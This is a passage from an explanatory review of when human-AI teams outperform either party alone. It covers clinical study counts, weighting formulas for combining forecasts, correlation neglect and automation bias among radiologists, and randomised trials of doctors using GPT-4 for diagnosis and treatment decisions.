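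For the colorectal lesions, the sum is 954 + 245 − 251 − 173 = 775 decisions out of 10,580, a gain of 7.3 points over the AI. The endoscopists' first answers were better than the AI's, so the synergy is the smaller gain over those answers, 359 decisions or 3.4 points.

Three of the seven studies showed synergy. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger set of studies.

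Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. I would expect such a trap to make clinicians abandon their own right answers, but the counts don't show them doing so.

When a clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer 91% of the time in the MRI study and about 85% of the time in the other three studies that failed to show synergy. In the colorectal study, which did show synergy, clinicians kept the right answer only 64% of the time.

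The failures came mostly from clinicians rejecting good advice. When the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, the radiologist stuck to the wrong answer 84% of the time in the MRI study. The rate was 59% to 66% in the other three failures, compared with 23% for the colorectal lesions and 19% for the X-rays. The colitis study is an exception because it showed a small synergy despite a rate of 66%. Part of the pattern also arises because a better AI leaves more cases where only the AI is right, so the same habit of sticking to one's first answer produces more wrong overrides.

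These results warrant some caution because Campagner and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some totals don't match the designs they describe. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans would make 1,440 decisions, not the reported 1,548, and seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would make 84, not the reported 288. The largest synergy in the table comes from the X-ray study, which used only those 12 images.

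The X-ray study also did not meet the Agreement condition. The orthopaedists initially agreed with the AI but then changed their answer 26 times, and 16 of those changes were for the worse. The study still showed synergy because the orthopaedists handled disagreements so well.

In the colitis study, more than half of the gain over the clinicians' first answers (a net 37 of 70 decisions) came from cases where the AI had agreed with those answers. The AI's answer can't have suggested those changes. A second look may have helped, and in this design any benefit from it counts towards the joint system's gain.

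### Averaging two numbers

For numerical estimates, such as sales forecasts, a formula can take a weighted average of the human's and the AI's answers. The best weights depend on how large each party's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the calculation to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

Assume that neither party is biased, so their errors average zero. Let σ_H and σ_A be the standard deviations of the human's and the AI's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the mean squared error of the average is

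V(w) = w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_A.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the human:

w* = (σ_A² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A).

Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the human's have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.2. A weighted average of their estimates is most accurate when the human's weight is 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14. Its mean squared error is then 0.914, about 9% lower than the AI's. Equal weights would give 1.45, which is 45% higher than the AI's.

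| Error correlation | Best weight on the human | Change in squared error at the best weight | Change with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −20% | +25% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −9% | +45% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | −1% | +65% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +75% |

So a person whose errors are twice the size of the AI's can still improve the AI's estimates if their own estimate gets only a small weight. Because V(w) is a parabola, the weighted average beats the AI alone for any human weight between 0 and 2w*, which is about 0.29 when the correlation is 0.2. Moving the AI's number a third of the way towards the person's would make it less accurate on average.

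The weaker party should get a positive weight only if ρ, the correlation between the two parties' errors, is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one, which is 0.5 here. Combining can help at much higher correlations when the parties are similarly accurate. If their errors were the same size, equal weights would still cut squared error by 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

Above the threshold, the formula gives the human a negative weight, so it moves the AI's estimate away from the human's. This can improve the estimate when both make the same error but the human's is larger. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is −0.33, which cuts squared error by 20%. But the gain depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the correlation, and few people would be happy to learn that a system uses their judgement this way.

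Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives the best weight directly from past cases, without assuming unbiased errors. If y is the right answer, h the human's estimate and a the AI's, then

w* = Σ(h − a)(y − a) / Σ(h − a)²,

with anything below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. The human deserves some weight if the truth tends to lie on the human's side of the AI's estimate, giving more importance to cases where the two differ a lot. An organisation with a few hundred old forecasts and their outcomes could calculate this in a spreadsheet, although a weight estimated from few cases might not suit new ones.

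Ferrario also proposes a stricter standard than synergy. The joint system's average loss must be lower than the average loss from taking the better of the two answers in every case. A procedure that only chooses between the human's answer and the AI's can at best match that loss, so it cannot meet the standard.

On a yes-or-no question, a combined probability that lies between the human's and the AI's can't be closer to the truth than both, because the truth is either 0 or 1. A combined numerical estimate can be closer than both, because the true value can lie between the two estimates.

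The stricter standard is useful for testing whether a combination produced something neither party had. It is too strict for deciding what to deploy, because nobody can always pick the better answer without already knowing the correct one.

### Why confidence isn't enough

Nobody knows in advance which override will be right, so a joint decision needs a rule for combining the two judgments. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that following whichever party is more certain, or averaging their probabilities, can backfire even when both parties judge their own uncertainty perfectly.

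Peng and colleagues prove a theorem about yes-or-no tasks scored by accuracy. Each party gives a probability, and both are *calibrated*, meaning that when a party says 30%, the answer is "yes" in exactly 30% of those cases. A fixed rule then produces an answer from the two probabilities alone. The theorem shows that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. Any rule that really combines the two will, in some situations, do worse than both.

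A small example shows how this can happen. Here are 15 cases:

| Cases | Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Truth | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | yes | no |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | yes | no |
| 7 | 30% | 30% | no | no |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | no | yes |

Suppose a human and an AI are both calibrated and judge the same 15 cases. Each gives a 60% chance of "yes" to five cases, of which three are "yes", and a 30% chance to the other ten, of which three are "yes", though not always the same ones. Each gets 10 of the 15 right alone, but following the more confident party or averaging the probabilities gets only 7 right. The 30% forecasts are correct on average, but every case where the other party disagrees with them turns out to be "yes".

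The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy, but it doesn't show that synergy is impossible or even rare, and it doesn't estimate how often situations like this one arise. Campagner and colleagues cite it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules based only on the two parties' accuracies, which is a stronger claim than Peng and colleagues prove.

Peng and colleagues identify three ways around the problem.

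- One party is completely certain. A calibrated party that says 0% or 100% is always right, so it is safe to follow. This suits an arrangement where the AI decides and a person steps in only for obvious mistakes, such as a broken-leg case. Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee.
- The two parties' predictions are independent. This is why majority votes can work well, but nobody can simply assume it of a person and an AI who look at the same evidence.
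- Someone has a record of both parties' past predictions alongside the right answers. In the example, a record would reveal that disagreement always means "yes" and that two forecasts of 60% always mean "no". A rule based on it would get all 15 cases right.

Most of the experiments in the pooled evidence gave participants none of these.

### Different strengths on different cases

A record of past cases helps most if it shows which types of case one party reliably handles better. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, build their model around such types, which they call regimes. The human and the algorithm each have an average loss in every regime (lower is better), and the joint system's loss is a weighted average of the two, with weights that can differ between regimes.

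They give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The losses are errors in grading how severe a disease is.

| | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the human | Joint system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of patient | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The joint system beats the algorithm even though the human is much worse on average, because the human has most of the influence on the kind of patient where the human is better. Suppose the weights stay the same but the parties' strengths are less distinct, with losses on the two kinds of patient of 1.00 and 0.50 for the human and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm. The joint loss is then 0.53, and the joint decision no longer beats the algorithm. If the human instead gets 90% of the weight on the first kind of patient and 10% on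 the second, the joint loss rises to 0.79, which is worse than either party alone.

Their general condition covers any number of regimes. If the algorithm is better on average, synergy requires

(average human loss − average algorithm loss) × average weight on the human < Cov(weight on the human, algorithm's loss − human's loss).

The left side is the performance lost by giving a weaker party any influence. The right side, a covariance, measures how strongly that influence is concentrated in the cases where the algorithm does relatively badly. In the example, the two sides are 0.125 and 0.175, and the difference of 0.05 equals the gain over the algorithm.

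A joint decision cannot beat both parties if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the human's judgment always gets the same weight. But the two parties don't need opposite strengths. Donahue and colleagues give an example where both do worse on the same kind of case, yet the joint system beats them because the human's advantage on the easier cases is large enough. This matters in practice because some cases, such as blurred scans, are harder for both.

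The result about constant weights doesn't apply to the numerical example above, where a constant weight of 0.14 reduced the error, because Donahue and colleagues assume that the joint loss in each regime lies between the two parties' losses. This rules out cases where the parties' errors cancel out. The assumption is reasonable when a person picks one diagnosis or the other, but not when a formula averages two numbers.

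The model also has a consequence for fairness, because if synergy occurs, the joint system can't improve on the unaided human for every kind of case. In the example, loss on the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 with the unaided human to 0.46 with the joint system. Donahue and colleagues say in their introduction that at least one group must do worse, but they prove only that at least one group fails to benefit. A perfect rule would leave the second kind of patient entirely to the human, so those patients' results wouldn't change.

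### How different are human and machine errors?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much people and image classifiers overlap. They distorted 1,200 photographs of everyday objects and animals to four different degrees. Their 145 participants sorted the images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five well-known neural networks did the same task and gave a probability for every category.

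A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs and estimated the correlation between the two members' underlying evidence, which is related to but distinct from the correlation between their errors. The evidence correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

Confidence was useful once the model had learned from past cases how to interpret it. On the most distorted images, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both parties' confidence and a correction for each party's typical mistakes raised accuracy to 74.8%. On the clearest images, the same additions raised it from 89.5% to 93.3%.

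Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, requiring a human-network pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. They found that the mixed pair did so only when the human and the network were fairly close in accuracy. As a rough guide, their formula implies that with a correlation of 0.4 between human and machine and 0.7 within each kind, the weaker party's evidence must be at least about 79% as strong as the stronger party's.

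An AI that is somewhat worse than people can therefore be a better partner than a second person, and the reverse can hold for an AI that is somewhat better. But the participants never saw the networks' answers, and a model trained on known answers combined the two sets of judgements. The study shows how much useful information those judgements contain, but not that a person could extract it.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a person who combines the AI's advice with their own judgment. Their key quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They assume the person treats the AI's advice as new evidence even where it rests on facts the person already has, an error known as correlation neglect.

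With low overlap, the person and AI together beat either alone until the AI becomes strong enough to do better by itself. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the pair beats either alone only once the AI improves. With high overlap, the pair is never best, however able the AI is. These results come from a model, and the boundaries depend on how badly the person double-counts the overlap.

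Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that rules combining answers and confidence can outperform both parties only when the correlation between the parties' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate parties, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. Two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time could then gain nothing from combining their answers this way if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

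The mathematics doesn't support this. Guo and colleagues say their threshold formula is exact only when both parties are close to guessing. At 75% accuracy, it gives a correlation threshold of 2.25. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula would never rule out synergy at that accuracy. Another of their formulas implies that a partner who guesses at random, with errors unrelated to the AI's, would raise a 90% accurate AI to 95%.

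The impossibility claim also conflicts with the kind of signal model they use. If two equally accurate parties each report their evidence through their confidence, averaging that evidence helps unless it is perfectly correlated.

Guo and colleagues report that their predictions closely match data from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But Guo and colleagues describe 4,000 human-AI pairs, although 145 participants and 20 versions of the networks can form only 2,900, and they leave the full derivations to an extended version. Their broader point that shared errors limit what a combination can gain agrees with the other models, but their threshold isn't safe to use for deciding whether a particular person and AI should work together.

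## Why do people lower the accuracy of a better AI?

When the AI is the better party, people usually lower its accuracy by overruling too many of its right answers.

Researchers have found four problems that help explain why people lower the accuracy of a better AI. People give the AI's advice too little weight. They treat it as new evidence when it rests on facts they have already used. They accept some of the AI's wrong advice, so they make too few correct overrides to make up for their mistaken ones. They often can't tell which cases they judge better than the AI does.

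### An AI that beat most radiologists

The best evidence on the first two habits comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read scans with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI was an academic model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, using only the image.

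The researchers ran the experiment in three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 read scans from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. The last 35 read scans from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller versions let the researchers compare how the same radiologist read the same scan in different conditions.

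Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists had seen the patients' histories, which probably lowers the AI's measured accuracy slightly.

The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. On these, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction would have done slightly better, with higher accuracy than 86% of them.

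The radiologists did not get that benefit. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%, so they evidently had and used helpful information that the AI lacked.

The average effect was zero because two opposite effects cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was near zero, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

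Agarwal and colleagues found a similar split when they sorted scans by the radiologist's unaided estimate. The AI helped where the radiologist had been unsure and hurt where the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent. This second comparison is harder to interpret because estimates vary from one reading to the next, so an unusually confident first reading tends to be followed by a less confident one even without any advice.

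### Too little weight

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far each prediction moved the radiologists' beliefs. Their model works with odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner would give this evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect", a form of under-reliance.

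Dislike of the AI doesn't seem to be the reason. Before they started, the radiologists had seen its published results and its output for 50 example patients. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

Under-weighting also can't explain why uncertain predictions made people's decisions worse. Someone who only under-weights good advice adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the advice changes their decision, they switch to the one an ideal reasoner would have made. They gain less from the AI than they could, but they should never do worse than they would without it.

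### Counting the same evidence twice

People probably lower the accuracy of a better AI because of correlation neglect, which means they treat evidence they share with the AI as if it were new. For example, a radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray share most of their evidence.

Suppose a finding is present in 20% of scans, and a radiologist notices a shadow that raises the probability to 50%. The AI also gives 50%, because of the same shadow. If the AI has detected nothing else, its answer adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats it as a second opinion counts the shadow twice. The shadow multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so counting it again gives 4:1, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI's answer only a quarter of full weight, as in the experiment, would reach about 59%, which is still too high.

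Uncertain predictions can even push people in the wrong direction. An AI estimate of 30% is above the usual 20%, so on its own it is evidence for the finding. But the radiologist is already at 50% because of the same shadow, and should probably take the AI's lower number as a sign that the shadow means less than they thought. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will raise their estimate instead of lowering it.

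When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average after seeing it, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. A model that included both under-weighting and correlation neglect fitted the data much better than models with under-weighting alone.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how a person who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI, compared with an ideal reasoner. The first column describes that person's response. The last row is a weighted average of the other rows.

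| Response to the AI if the overlap is ignored | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than ideal | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, further than ideal | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

The average error was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ideal use of the AI would have removed roughly a third of it. In practice, the gains on a quarter of the readings offset small losses on the rest.

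These estimates are less certain than the finding that uncertain predictions lowered accuracy, which comes directly from comparing readings with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it relies on a statistical model of what each radiologist already knew. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

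Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to AI, rather than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. They also calculated the cheapest arrangement for lung opacities, assuming a radiologist costs $10 a case. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

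Nobody tried this arrangement on new patients. It treats each finding separately and assumes the radiologists would keep making the same errors. If they combined their own judgment with the AI's predictions correctly, under the best policy they would use the AI in many more cases.

### How much does double-counting cost?

Amin and colleagues work out when the harm from double-counting exceeds the benefit of the advice. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of the error in someone's information, so higher is better. The precision of what everyone knows beforehand is τ₀, that of the person's own information is τ_H, and that of the AI's information is τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

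The expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who sees the AI's answer and ignores the overlap, it is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error they would have if all the information really were independent. The second is the penalty for the overlap.

Here are the errors when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%:

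| Precision of the AI | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, double-counting | Human with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse, although its advice contains some new information. When the AI is as good as the person, the two together do better than either alone, despite the double-counting. With the strongest AI, the person does much better than they would alone but still worse than the AI.

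The formula also gives thresholds for the model's low, moderate and high overlap. Overlap is low when it is below one half. Above that, advice helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). In the example, this threshold is 0.4, and the AI does better alone once its precision passes about 1.2. For this person, overlap is high enough to rule out synergy from 75%.

The bottom row also suggests a limit to what training people could achieve. Someone who stopped double-counting would no longer make the strong AI's estimates worse, but would beat it by less than 1%, because they have so little to add.

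Amin and colleagues say that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This doesn't quite follow from their model, in which the AI can learn only from evidence it has access to. With an overlap of 10%, the AI would need nearly six times the person's precision before it did better alone. If it can't access much of the useful evidence, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, it may run out of evidence before it reaches that precision.

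The person in the model also gives the AI's advice full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it less. Giving the advice less weight reduces the error from double-counting but makes less use of any new information in it.

### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the most discussed problem with AI advice, but it can't by itself make a joint system less accurate than the AI, because someone who accepts all the advice matches the AI. It removes the correct overrides that would otherwise make up for the right answers people reject. It can also make people perform much worse than they would without AI.

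*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods that measured how much AI can worsen people's performance. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care patients and rate their concern about each. Good performance meant more concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and less for the others. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

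Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that they were equally concerned about the emergency patients and the others, and a larger fall that they were more concerned about the others. The highlighted notes made little difference when a prediction was present, much like the explanations in the pooled experiments.

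*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. Nurses working alone found it easy to assess some of the patients whom the algorithm misjudged. A person should be able to correct the AI in these cases, but when nurses saw a misleading prediction, they misjudged the patients too.

The loss from the worst predictions was nearly twice the gain from the best ones, but the average effect depends on how often the AI is misleading. If every prediction were either as helpful as the best or as harmful as the worst, an AI that was right nine times out of ten would still improve performance by roughly 40% on average. That improvement might not be enough in intensive care, where a few missed emergencies could matter more than many slightly better ratings.

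Experienced specialists also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

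The last column applies the two accuracy rates to those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40, or 70%. The least experienced radiologists would have scored about 8 points higher by copying every suggestion. They were misled by most of the wrong suggestions but also departed from a fifth of the right ones, so they relied on the AI both too much and too little.

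Dratsch and colleagues showed a suggestion on every mammogram, so their study can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. A simulated study of 223 doctors and nurses included judgements made without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below its unaided level. Right advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would raise someone's accuracy from 50% to 91%. The same review notes that people defer to an AI more readily when its answer is harder to check.

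Language models may make the problem worse, because fluent and confident prose can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a leading model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. The review doesn't report the size of the effect, so the trial can't be compared with the mammogram experiment.

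### Do people dislike algorithms or prefer them?

Psychologists have produced two well-known and apparently contradictory results about people's attitudes to algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 paper of that name. They asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that affected their pay. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

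Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated a number, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it.

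The clearest difference between the experiments is that Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the algorithm's errors, while Logg and colleagues usually gave advice without revealing the right answer. People seem to start with high expectations of an algorithm and to be unforgiving when it falls short.

Logg and colleagues found that participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. They also found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Their situation is closer to that of a doctor or judge, who compares an AI's advice with their own trained judgement.

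Neither result shows whether people give an algorithm the right amount of weight. Suppose the best estimate would put 86% of the weight on an AI's answer. Someone who moves halfway towards the AI's answer, but only a third of the way towards a human adviser's, prefers the algorithm but still gives it far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues say their finding echoes that of Dietvorst and colleagues, but the radiologists could have under-weighted the AI just as much without being averse to algorithms.

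People don't always become less willing to use an AI after seeing it make mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%.

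Agreement rates can't show whether the radiologists learned that the AI was reliable or stopped checking so carefully. In the opposite kind of disagreement, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. On 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but a treated clot can also clear in that time.

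### Knowing when you are right

These errors would matter less if people knew which advice to reject. Morey, Rayo and Woods's follow-up analyses suggest that their participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong. Neither lack of effort nor a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI seemed to be the cause.

Researchers have made more progress on the simpler question of whether people know how good they are overall. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) studied the same 227 radiologists and compared each one's average confidence without AI with their average accuracy. The closer the two were, the better calibrated the radiologist.

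Across 15 findings, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points on average, about as much as the average gain itself. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, presumably because they had more errors to correct. In an earlier experiment, Caplin, Martin and colleagues found both patterns among online workers who judged from photographs whether people were over 21.

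The calibration result is fairly fragile. It just misses the usual threshold for significance if every radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054), and it isn't significant in two of the three versions of the experiment when each is analyzed separately. It is also a correlation, and better-calibrated radiologists may be more careful in other ways, so training people to be calibrated might not improve their use of AI.

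Good average calibration isn't enough for synergy. Someone who is right on 80% of cases and says "80% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show when they should overrule a better AI.

Martin also tried a more detailed measure, which groups judgements by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy within each group. Radiologists who did better on that measure did not gain significantly more from the AI. Radiologists also need to know where the AI tends to fail, which the measure does not capture. A radiologist could judge their own chances of being right perfectly on every scan and still not know this.

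## Do doctors with a language model diagnose better than the model alone?

In randomised trials, doctors who used a language model have scored from about level with the model alone to about 20 percentage points below it, and no major trial has shown them clearly ahead. We might have expected doctors to get more out of a language model such as ChatGPT, which can discuss a whole case, give reasons and answer questions, than out of the single-task AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which gave radiologists a probability.

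### The first trial

The best-known result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023 the researchers recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties, about half of them still in training, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

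The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. After adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

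GPT-4's 92% is its score under a marking scheme, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Only 4 of the scheme's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 are for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them. A doctor who recognises the disease at once but writes short notes loses marks, because a missing answer scores zero. Doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, while GPT-4 can produce a thorough answer in seconds. GPT-4's score also comes from only 18 answers, three per case, and its lead over doctors with the usual sources could plausibly be from 2 to 30 percentage points.

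Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts. The doctors might also have stuck with their first idea, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations, but later trials help separate them.

### Treatment decisions

The same group's other trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested doctors on management, meaning decisions about treatment and further testing. The researchers gave 92 doctors five cases and revealed the information in stages, as it would emerge in a hospital. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, doctors with the usual sources 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%.

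This is augmentation, and doctors with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. But the interval for their score minus the model's runs from −9.0 to 7.2 points, so either could be clearly better.

Graders gave credit for right answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones, which favours longer answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7, which was still statistically significant. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their fuller answers were not noticeably safer. In a separate rating of possible harm, graders judged 7.7% of them capable of severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the other doctors' answers.

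Wei Xing, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thinks the near-identical scores suggest that doctors were unconsciously deferring to GPT-4. But the averages could also match if doctors missed some of GPT-4's good points and made up for it with their own. A simpler explanation for the small gap is that GPT-4 had a smaller lead over unaided doctors to begin with, about 7 points here compared with 16 in the diagnosis trial.

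### A chatbot designed to collaborate

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap in diagnosis. They reused the six cases and marking scheme from Goh and colleagues' trial, but gave GPT-4 standing instructions to work as a collaborator. After the doctor and GPT-4 had each analysed the case, GPT-4 produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. A researcher showed the doctors how to paste the entire case into the chat, so they didn't have to decide which facts to include.

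Seventy doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-seven saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, and they averaged 85%. The other 43 answered first with their usual sources, then revised after seeing GPT-4's opinion, and their average rose from 75% to 82%. The 75% is also used as the human-alone score for the whole trial.

The paper reports GPT-4's score alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, also included the 90% and 87% figures. The 90% looks like the median rounded up, and the doctors' scores are means, so 87% is probably the fairer comparison. Compared with 87%, the doctors scored 2 points lower in one workflow and 5 points lower in the other.

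The difference from GPT-4 alone was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the doctors did as well as GPT-4. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect differences of 10 points between the two workflows, and they scored only 30 answers from GPT-4 alone. They may also have slightly underrated GPT-4, because it proposed seven next steps in no stated order of importance and the graders counted only the first three.

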